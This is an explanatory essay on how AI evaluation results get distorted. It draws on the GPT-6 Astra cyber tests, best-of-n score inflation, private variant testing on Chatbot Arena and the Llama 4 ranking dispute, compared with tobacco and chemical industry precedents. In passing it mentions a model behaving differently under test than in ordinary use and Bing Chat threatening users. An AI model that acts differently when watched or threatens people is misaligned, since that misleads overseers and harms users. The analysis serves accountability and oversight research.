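# Manipulation and suppression of AI evaluation results

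## What are AI evaluation results, and who gains from distorting them?

An AI evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence system, and its result is a score, rating or written finding. A capability evaluation measures a model's useful or dangerous abilities, such as writing working software or breaking into a computer network. A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves or how well its safeguards hold, for instance how often it refuses to help with an attack. Developers run many of these tests on their own models and publish the results themselves.

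Other people act on published evaluation results. A regulator may demand more safeguards, a customer may pick one model over another, or an investor may revise what a company is worth. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats evaluation as part of the decision itself, because the results directly affect whether a company deploys a system, rolls it back or lets it act with less supervision. Anyone with a stake in such a decision therefore has an interest in the results. Manipulating evaluation results means fabricating or shaping them to influence the decision, and suppressing them means delaying them or leaving them out.

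### From test to decision

For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested how well its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could attack computer systems. Because of the results, OpenAI changed the model's release date and who had full access to it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which further safeguards become compulsory. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Testing these abilities on real systems would be unsafe, so testers use stand-ins. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024)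 describe the usual sequence: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some protective action if it succeeds. They worry about the inference that a model must be safe if it fails the proxy tasks.

Someone has to choose which tests to run on an AI model. OpenAI's choices included ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule) built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also explains that the company retired two older cyber tests because models had saturated them, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguished one model from another.

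Someone also has to choose which variant of the model to test, such as a checkpoint saved during training, a specially tuned build, or the product that customers get. OpenAI's policy calls for a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Results from before the developer applies safeguards such as refusal training and filters are called pre-mitigation results, and those from afterwards are called post-mitigation results. The two can differ greatly. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the cyber results it shows there reflect a special access programme for security work and not the default product, so they describe something ordinary customers cannot buy.

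Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the institute's methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, giving the model extra training on the kind of task being tested, getting round its safeguards, and building a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks like a lack of ability, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, the score comes out too high. A model may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

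Evaluators have discretion in how they score a test, and their choices can change the result substantially. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any attempt ended with the model running code of its choice on the target. A hypothetical model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, each independent of the others, would score 25% on one attempt but 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, on the best of five. Best-of-five scoring is useful for estimating what a patient attacker could achieve, but it is a poor guide for a customer who wants to know how often the tool works. Evaluators also choose how to count refusals. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI reports 48.44% for Astra and 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores exceed OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, but if the level had been 55%, only the adjusted score would have exceeded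 it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that material in the model's training data had inflated the score. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and used two zero-days in the process.

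Results like these then go to internal review. Under the 2025 policy OpenAI's staff compile them in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which recommends what to do; top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Crossing it does not settle the matter. The determination also rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". (By August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

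The review of Astra moved quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first time it had used that level. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. On 3 September it released the model with its system card, the document (also called a model report) in which a developer publishes evaluation results.

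Most outsiders first see evaluation results in the model report. It gives them the scores and the company's reasoning, sometimes with redactions, but shows little of the choices made beforehand. Even so, regulators increasingly rely on such material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the company's internal risk procedures as its way of meeting California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. El Filali and Bedar observe that European law requires providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them by "state of the art" methods but largely leaves the providers to work out what those methods are.

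### Two opposite incentives

OpenAI presented Astra's 100% cyber score as evidence of danger in its safety documents and as an achievement on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, where it appeared next to a claim that the model is state of the art in cybersecurity. TechSpot reported both interpretations in one article.

A developer gains from high scores on useful skills, which bring customers and investment, and from low scores on dangerous skills, because crossing a capability threshold brings delay, expensive safeguards and restricted sales, as it did here. Often the same skill is both useful and dangerous. Defenders pay for the ability to find unknown flaws in a browser, and attackers want it too. A developer would profit most from a high score in its advertising and a low score for the same ability in its risk assessment. It could get both without falsifying anything, by trying hard in one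 test and not very hard in the other.

OpenAI did not do that with ExploitBench. It published the high number in both places and accepted the delays, which is decent evidence that it was not playing down Astra's cyber skill. But publishing the number was not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because describing a product as "too capable to release in full" also makes it look good.

Developers' incentive to distort evaluation results is well recognised. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what companies study and why, notes that a company may prefer to develop its own safety evaluations so that it can shape them to its benefit, and may want them to lack rigour so that its systems are less likely to fail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise acknowledges that developers have reasons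 to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively. These incentives show that developers would gain from distorting results, not that they have done so.

Other incentives favour accuracy. Engineers need accurate results to tell whether a recent change broke the model, a use that El Filali and Bedar call the builder's view of evaluation. A company that understates a danger also bears the consequences if an accident follows. There is therefore probably less temptation to distort the results that a developer's own engineers see than those that reach the public or the people who decide about release.

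### The other interested parties

Governments want to anticipate developments in AI. The AI Security Institute lists preparedness and national security among its reasons for testing, and both require accurate results, though not always published ones. A ministry trying to attract investment from AI companies presumably also prefers reassuring findings to alarming ones.

Rivals read each other's results closely. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) warns that results shared before release could tip off competitors, who might then rush their own models out and spend less time on safety. Rivals also have a more direct interest, because finding that another company's model is dangerous can save them money. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without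 comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the situation rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Investors who already hold shares gain from impressive capability scores and from avoiding delays, at least until they sell, while those about to buy want accurate results. Any reorganisation of risk assessment before a share sale therefore attracts suspicion, whether or not it is deserved. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its catastrophic-risk team across existing teams, which the company described as streamlining before a stock-market listing, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputed the report and told TNW that it had not disbanded the team. The dispute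 concerns reporting lines and does not involve any altered result.

Benchmark makers want developers to use their tests, and developers have little use for a test that models already pass. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created a widely used coding benchmark, as saying that a test is already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch, and that the best score on a good test should start between 0.1% and 10%. Makers therefore benefit from low early scores. Faulty questions also keep scores low, so makers have less reason to look for them quickly.

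Third-party evaluators, the organisations outside a developer that test its models or inspect its practices, are in the most delicate position because they depend on the developer for access. To test a model well, the AI Security Institute asks for a variant without refusal training, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, technical discussions with the developer's staff and the developer's own results for comparison. A developer can refuse any of these requests unless the law requires it to comply. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* raises the worry that companies may prefer to work with evaluators whose tests are easier, which would reward evaluators for leniency. Some developers also have publication control, the power to edit or block what an evaluator reports.

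Campaigners who want AI development to stop gain from alarming results, and those who oppose regulation gain from unalarming ones. Both groups seldom run the tests, so their influence comes mostly from choosing which results to repeat and which caveats to leave out.

### Telling distortion from error, judgement and secrecy

Most wrong or missing numbers in AI evaluations are probably not lies, even though many people have an interest in the results. The right response to an error or omission depends on whether it was meant to deceive.

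Deliberate distortion means knowing what the evidence shows and getting others to believe something else, by inventing a result, hiding one, or wording one misleadingly. A published score almost never proves this by itself, but internal messages, testimony, or logs of test runs that someone discarded after seeing the results can.

Honest errors are common because evaluation software is easy to get wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, to correct a misconfiguration. OpenAI also found that one of its biology tests leaked information. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would, but some checkpoints inferred that only one would from a variable name containing "single_true". An honest error has a cause that other people can reproduce. Over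 many reports, honest errors should also sometimes help the developer and sometimes hurt it. If a developer's corrections nearly always improve its position, either the errors are not honest or its staff look for errors only when they dislike the result.

That last possibility is motivated judgement, and it probably accounts for more distortion than lying does. Without intending to deceive anyone, people check unwelcome scores more carefully than welcome ones, or they settle an open question in the convenient direction and believe the reasons they give for it. AI evaluation has many open questions, such as where to set warning thresholds. OpenAI calls the thresholds in its newer biology tests preliminary and admits that some are difficult to set. One test involved predicting how well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Its threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best variant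 scored 0.45, so a modest change in the threshold would not have affected the outcome. Another involved predicting whether altered virus shells of a kind used to deliver genes will package properly. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so a threshold 12% lower would have changed the outcome. OpenAI consulted outside experts on both thresholds, and there is no sign that it picked either to suit the result, but readers have to take that partly on trust.

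A dated record made before the test would remove much of the need for trust. Staff at the AI Security Institute prepare one before they receive a model, listing the tasks, the scoring, the planned analysis and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. This practice, called pre-registration, still leaves the final prompts and settings open. Another check is to give the same data to people with no stake in the answer and see whether they reach the same judgement.

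Secrecy can also be entirely proper. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had used two zero-days but withheld the details while it reported them to the software's maintainers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and Shevlane and colleagues add that another developer could train a model on published test questions. This kind of secrecy covers methods rather than findings. A developer can withhold every prompt and exploit and still report that a model has crossed a threshold, which is one of the options Shevlane and colleagues propose. Such secrecy also tends to be temporary, ending, for instance, once the maintainers have fixed the flaw.

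Redactions for commercial secrecy are harder to judge. OpenAI's policy allows it to redact published results to protect intellectual property as well as safety, but the same paragraph can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing result. Only someone who has read both versions can tell which one the redaction protects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a limited check. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an independent third party will review the company's risk report if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore judges how heavy its own redactions are. In April 2026 it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in choosing the company's directors, the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers.

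## What forms does the distortion of research take?

Other fields have already worked out which forms the distortion of research takes. The narrowest category is research misconduct, which United States federal policy defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking other people's ideas, results or words without giving credit. Investigators must also establish that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest errors and differences of opinion do not count. The policy covers research that involves federal money, so a company that tests its own AI model at its own expense normally falls outside it, although laws on fraud and advertising may still apply.

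Inventing a benchmark score would be fabrication, and deleting failed attempts from a log before calculating a success rate would be falsification. Most distortion requires neither. Suppose a company runs 20 independent studies of a product that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that study, every number in it is accurate, but readers will wrongly believe that the product works.

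Selective reporting means publishing some tests, runs or outcomes and leaving out others because of what they show. One form is publication bias, in which welcome or striking results are published more often than others, a pattern familiar from trials of antidepressants. Another is selective outcome reporting, in which researchers measure several outcomes in a single study and report only those that turned out well. Spin is wording that makes accurately reported results seem to support more than they do. For example, an evaluator might correctly report that a model refused 95% of harmful requests, then announce that the model is safe.

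### Typologies of corporate influence

In 2010 White and Bero compared how five industries had influenced research: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, lead, vinyl chloride and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They studied company documents, most of them released through lawsuits, and found six shared strategies. Companies shaped research questions to get predetermined answers. They funded and published research that suited them and suppressed research that did not. They also distorted public discussion of research, changed or set scientific standards in their favour, and took favourable findings directly to decision makers and the public, bypassing the usual scientific channels.

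*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) used those six strategies as a starting point. The researchers collected 68 texts on corporate influence, 17 from database searches and the rest from bibliographies, experts' recommendations and web alerts. They coded the texts line by line, adding a category whenever a practice did not fit. One author did the initial coding and another repeated it for a fifth of the papers. They identified 64 specific practices and grouped them into 19 "meso-strategies" and five "macro-strategies". The practices came from eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco.

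The five macro-strategies run from the laboratory to the legislature:

- Influence how scientists conduct and publish research. A mining company in Papua New Guinea underestimated the harm from its mine by failing to measure certain variables.
- Influence how people interpret research. Industry-funded scientists reanalysed data linking the metal beryllium to lung cancer and changed some parameters, after which the link was no longer statistically significant.
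- Influence which research people hear about. Coca-Cola created a health institute whose statements on nutrition appeared to come from an unbiased source.
- Influence how policymakers use research. Philip Morris was the driving force behind a US law that lets companies challenge the science on which agencies rely.
- Manufacture trust, either by advertising ties to respected scientists or by hiding the company's involvement.

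A company can benefit as much from controlling the standard of proof as from controlling the data. When evidence showed that second-hand smoke caused disease, tobacco companies campaigned for a rule that regulators should disregard any exposure that less than doubles the chance of illness (a relative risk below two). The relative risks for second-hand smoke were about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. The rule would have dismissed both findings without anyone disputing the measurements, even though a 30% rise in something as common as heart disease affects a great many people. An AI developer that sets its own warning threshold for a dangerous capability has a similar opportunity to dismiss results without disputing them.

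Legg and colleagues found that each of the eight industries used at least four of the five macro-strategies. The number of meso-strategies ranged from 10 for gambling to all 19 for tobacco, but that ranking probably reflects lawsuits as much as conduct, because courts have forced far more documents out of tobacco companies than out of casinos. Legg and colleagues also searched for texts to fill gaps in their typology. Their work is good evidence of what companies have done, but it doesn't show how often they do it. Distorting research is also only part of the wider effort to influence policy. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, list six kinds of action by the tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling industries, including shaping evidence to create doubt, lobbying and litigation.

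### What internal documents revealed

Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, found 37 articles that drew on internal documents from the pharmaceutical industry. Of these, 28 described influence over scientific knowledge, many of them through more than one practice. Nineteen articles described ghostwriting or company-managed publication, 16 described non-disclosure or selective reporting, nine described the playing down of negative trial results, seven described conflicts of interest and six described biased trial design. The categories do not include inventing data.

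Eli Lilly's schizophrenia drug Zyprexa shows how these practices combine. Publication-planning firms managed the scientific account of the drug from the start, ghostwriters drafted journal articles, and the company reported its trial data selectively and played down negative results.

The counts are of articles, several of which concern the same few drugs. Nearly all the documents came from legal proceedings, which people tend to bring where they already suspect wrongdoing. Gagnon and Dong argue that the number of drugs is small because documents are hard to obtain, and that the practices are normal across the industry. They may be right, but a sample drawn from lawsuits cannot show that.

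The makers of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, relied more on withholding research. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published literature. By 1970 DuPont knew from its own laboratory that one of these chemicals, C8, was highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. The paper estimates that public health researchers learned this forty years later. DuPont did not publish such studies, including one from 1979 in which the same laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a closely related compound and both died within two days.

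In 1978 DuPont's physician found that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon as among employees elsewhere. The company had two laboratories re-examine the tests. Their measurements showed the same trends, but the laboratories defined the normal range differently. DuPont chose the more permissive range and, without needing to change any measurements, reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a work-related health problem.

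The company's public statements also sometimes differed from its internal ones. A survey of eight pregnancies among DuPont workers exposed to C-8 found two babies with birth defects of the eye. Eight pregnancies are too few to prove a cause, but a 1981 memo prepared for employees stated, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." American law required the company to report substantial risks to the Environmental Protection Agency, which took action against it in 2004 for failing to do so. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects, together less than 2% of what it earned from the chemical in a year.

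Gaber and colleagues, who include Bero, found evidence of four of White and Bero's six strategies, and suppression was the main one. The collection they studied is small, at 39 documents, and far from random, because a lawyer who had sued DuPont assembled it. Other documents may contain evidence of the remaining two strategies.

### Pressure from government funders

Funders other than companies also resist unfavourable results. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues contacted researchers behind 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and substance use. Researchers from 104 of the trials (50%) replied. McCrabb's team asked them whether a funder had done any of seven things, such as delaying a report until a more favourable time, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit the researchers. Of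 the 98 who answered, 18 (18%) reported at least one. The most common, reported by nine, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable.

The true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents had experienced suppression, to 59%, if all of them had. Authors funded by ministries, local councils and other general government agencies reported suppression most often (28%, compared with 19% for those funded by dedicated research agencies), but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. No author of an industry-funded trial reported suppression, but this doesn't show that industry funders suppress less, because the sample included only published trials and would have missed any that a funder had kept entirely from publication.

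Delaying research can keep evidence from legislators. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key evidence because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed it.

### The same forms in AI evaluation

Technology companies are a closer comparison than chemical makers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how these companies influence research on their own products, mostly social media, without committing fraud.

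One of their examples concerns statistical significance. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. When Meta's researchers measured Facebook's benefits for well-being, they used a more lenient limit of 0.1. In a study of the 2020 American election, Meta and its academic partners found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes they had tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so they classed the effect as not significant. It would have been significant under the 0.1 limit used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and nothing here proves bad faith, but the classification depended on a choice of limit that few readers notice.

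Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during that election project and did not disclose them when the research came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The AI equivalent would be running a safety evaluation with extra filters on and then selling the model without them.

Selective publication is harder to demonstrate. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. The authors know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, but think the company had probably tried some. Their guess is reasonable, but only internal records could confirm it.

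A company can also avoid an unwelcome result by not running the test. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes similar advice from a legal guide, which warns companies against putting dangers in writing because an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court.

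In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics, such as the effects of AI.

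The table below applies the main forms of distortion to the stages of an AI evaluation. "AI case" means there is a documented example involving AI models or research on them. "Other technology" means the example involves a technology company's non-AI product, so it doesn't show whether the same conduct occurs in AI evaluation. "Conceivable" means the method could work, but neither Bak-Coleman and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues describe an example.

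| Form | Stage and method | Precedent in other fields | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricate | Scoring: staff record a score that the test did not produce | The legal definition of misconduct covers it, but it is not among Gagnon and Dong's categories | Conceivable |
| Shape the test | Design and running: staff choose easy tasks, weak elicitation or a flattering variant | A mining company left harmful effects unmeasured | AI case: Meta entered a chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 in a public ranking and released a different one |
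| Select | Internal review: staff keep the best runs or outcomes and drop the rest | Drug companies reported trial data selectively | Other technology: Facebook published a successful measure against hate speech and, as far as is known, no failures |
| Delay | Before publication: managers hold a result until the decision has passed | A British ministry held back alcohol research | Other technology: Meta gave outside researchers data almost two years late, with no sign of intent |
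| Omit | Model report: the developer leaves out a test or an incident | DuPont kept animal studies to itself | AI case: Microsoft published no report on Bing Chat's behaviour |
| Spin | Model report or launch: the developer words an accurate result misleadingly | Drug companies played down negative results | AI case: Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" |

The last two AI cases fit only loosely. Microsoft withheld an explanation of Bing Chat's misbehavior in public use, not a test score, and Google's instruction concerned research papers. These cases show that AI companies sometimes control unflattering information, but not that they distort evaluation results.

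### Do AI developers resemble tobacco companies?

In 1954 American tobacco companies promised, in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, to cooperate with anyone whose job was to protect public health. They set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it had awarded $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla see a parallel in large technology companies, which responded to public criticism by funding research on AI ethics. Google, for example, publicised more than 200 papers on responsible AI in 2020. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's candour from a large number of publications.

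They also traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among professors whose funding sources they could identify, 52% had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The share was 58% (19 of 33) for those who had written on AI ethics, and 97% (32 of 33) when past jobs, internships and student funding were included. The companies do not appear to have singled out ethicists, since professors working on AI in general had the same 58% rate of direct funding (48 of 83). The percentages also exclude professors whose funding could not be established, and including them lowers the 97% to 65%.

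Casper and colleagues compare debates about AI with past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies insisted that nobody yet had enough evidence to justify regulation. They see the same argument in the AI debates and cite an article calling for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. It later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. It is fair to criticize the failure to disclose. The resemblance between the arguments is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is thin would make much the same argument. Casper and colleagues also caution that people who call for evidence-based policy are a varied group.

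There are good reasons to doubt the comparison between technology and tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla call it imperfect and note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They do not claim that these companies intend to influence academics, whereas lawsuits exposed files that show what tobacco executives intended. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a strong negative reaction, which helps get readers' attention but does not make the analogy more accurate.

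Some AI developers also publish findings that hurt them. OpenAI did so with Astra's cyberattack score, even though this led to delays. By contrast, when Philip Morris's own research on nicotine addiction in rats produced damaging results, the company told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. Outsiders can also test an AI model once it is on sale, whereas the harm from PFAS took decades to establish. But they cannot test a variant that the developer keeps to itself, and a developer trying to influence a release decision may need to hide a result for only a few weeks.

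The comparison with the tobacco industry probably fits some findings better than others. A high score for cyberattack skills also serves as advertising for an AI model, while evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had no marketing value for tobacco companies. Evidence that a chatbot threatens its users doesn't help sell it either, so with findings of that kind an AI developer's incentives look much more like those of Philip Morris.

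## How can a capability score be made to look higher?

A developer can raise a model's capability score without inventing numbers or improving the model if it can see results before choosing how to run the test or which runs to publish. Picking the luckiest of several similar results usually adds a few percentage points, while changing the software around a model can add tens of points.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

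Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 70% right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the model's true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If a developer tests one variant, its score is as likely to be too high as too low, but if the developer tests ten and publishes only the best score, that score will almost always be too high.

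If the ten variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors, or 3 points, too high. With 27 variants, it will be about 2 standard errors, or 4 points, too high. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

| Variants tested | Average gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain in points, independent errors | Gain in points, errors correlated at 0.75 |
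|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The last column is closer to what happens on most benchmarks, because all the variants answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to suit this family of models, every variant scores higher, and the developer gains from choosing among them only to the extent that their luck differs. When the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, this gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to give similar answers, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

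Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies vary by about 2 points, as much as their scores vary by luck. If the errors are independent, the best of ten will score about 4.5 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will come from higher true accuracy. A developer that releases this variant has picked a better product, but its published score is about 2 points too high. Testing the winner again on fresh questions, and publishing only that second score, would remove the excess.

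### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Variants' scores share much less random error on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, because each variant faces different visitors, prompts and opponents. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each contestant's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

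Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find privately tested models, they also collected about 5,800 contests of their own from the site and recorded the models' outputs about their identity. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for tasks with images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they withdrew.

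It is less clear how much this helped Meta. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

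Singh and colleagues also ran trials on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was within the margin of error. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the best of many scores exploits that margin. The margins were about ±21 points. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points from luck. That is far less than 100 points but enough to climb several places. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

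LMArena also argued that the luck disappears over time, since visitors keep voting after a model's release. But developers quote the score on launch day. The site used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so a launch score could be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose which model to release. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark such a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. This remedy is sensible, and it partly concedes that luck can inflate a launch score.

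The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site could handle, and that it had helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, to test nine. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. Both sides have a stake in the ranking, since Cohere's models compete in it and LMArena's reputation depends on it. The NeurIPS conference later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and the abstract of that version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

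In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed because the policy lets a developer test dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest. He added that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well each company builds models.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related benchmark, went from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows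 that a developer can train a model to score higher with a particular judge without making it much better at other tasks.

### Llama 4 and the use of different variants

Meta appears to have done something similar with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, promoted a model called Maverick and reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version placed second. But Meta had released a different version to the public. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

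LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could see why it had done so well. The model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The site's optional "style control" adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting on votes. With it on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so either Meta had changed more than style or the adjustment doesn't account for some of what voters like. The drop to 32nd may also look worse than it was, because the score differences between models were often small.

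LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected from developers. LMArena then tightened the rules.

Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, wrote in a statement published by VentureBeat, "That's simply not true and we would never do that." He said users had noticed uneven quality because other services had not yet finished setting up the model. Both claims may be true, but neither explains why Meta advertised a ranking earned by a version it had not released.

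In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

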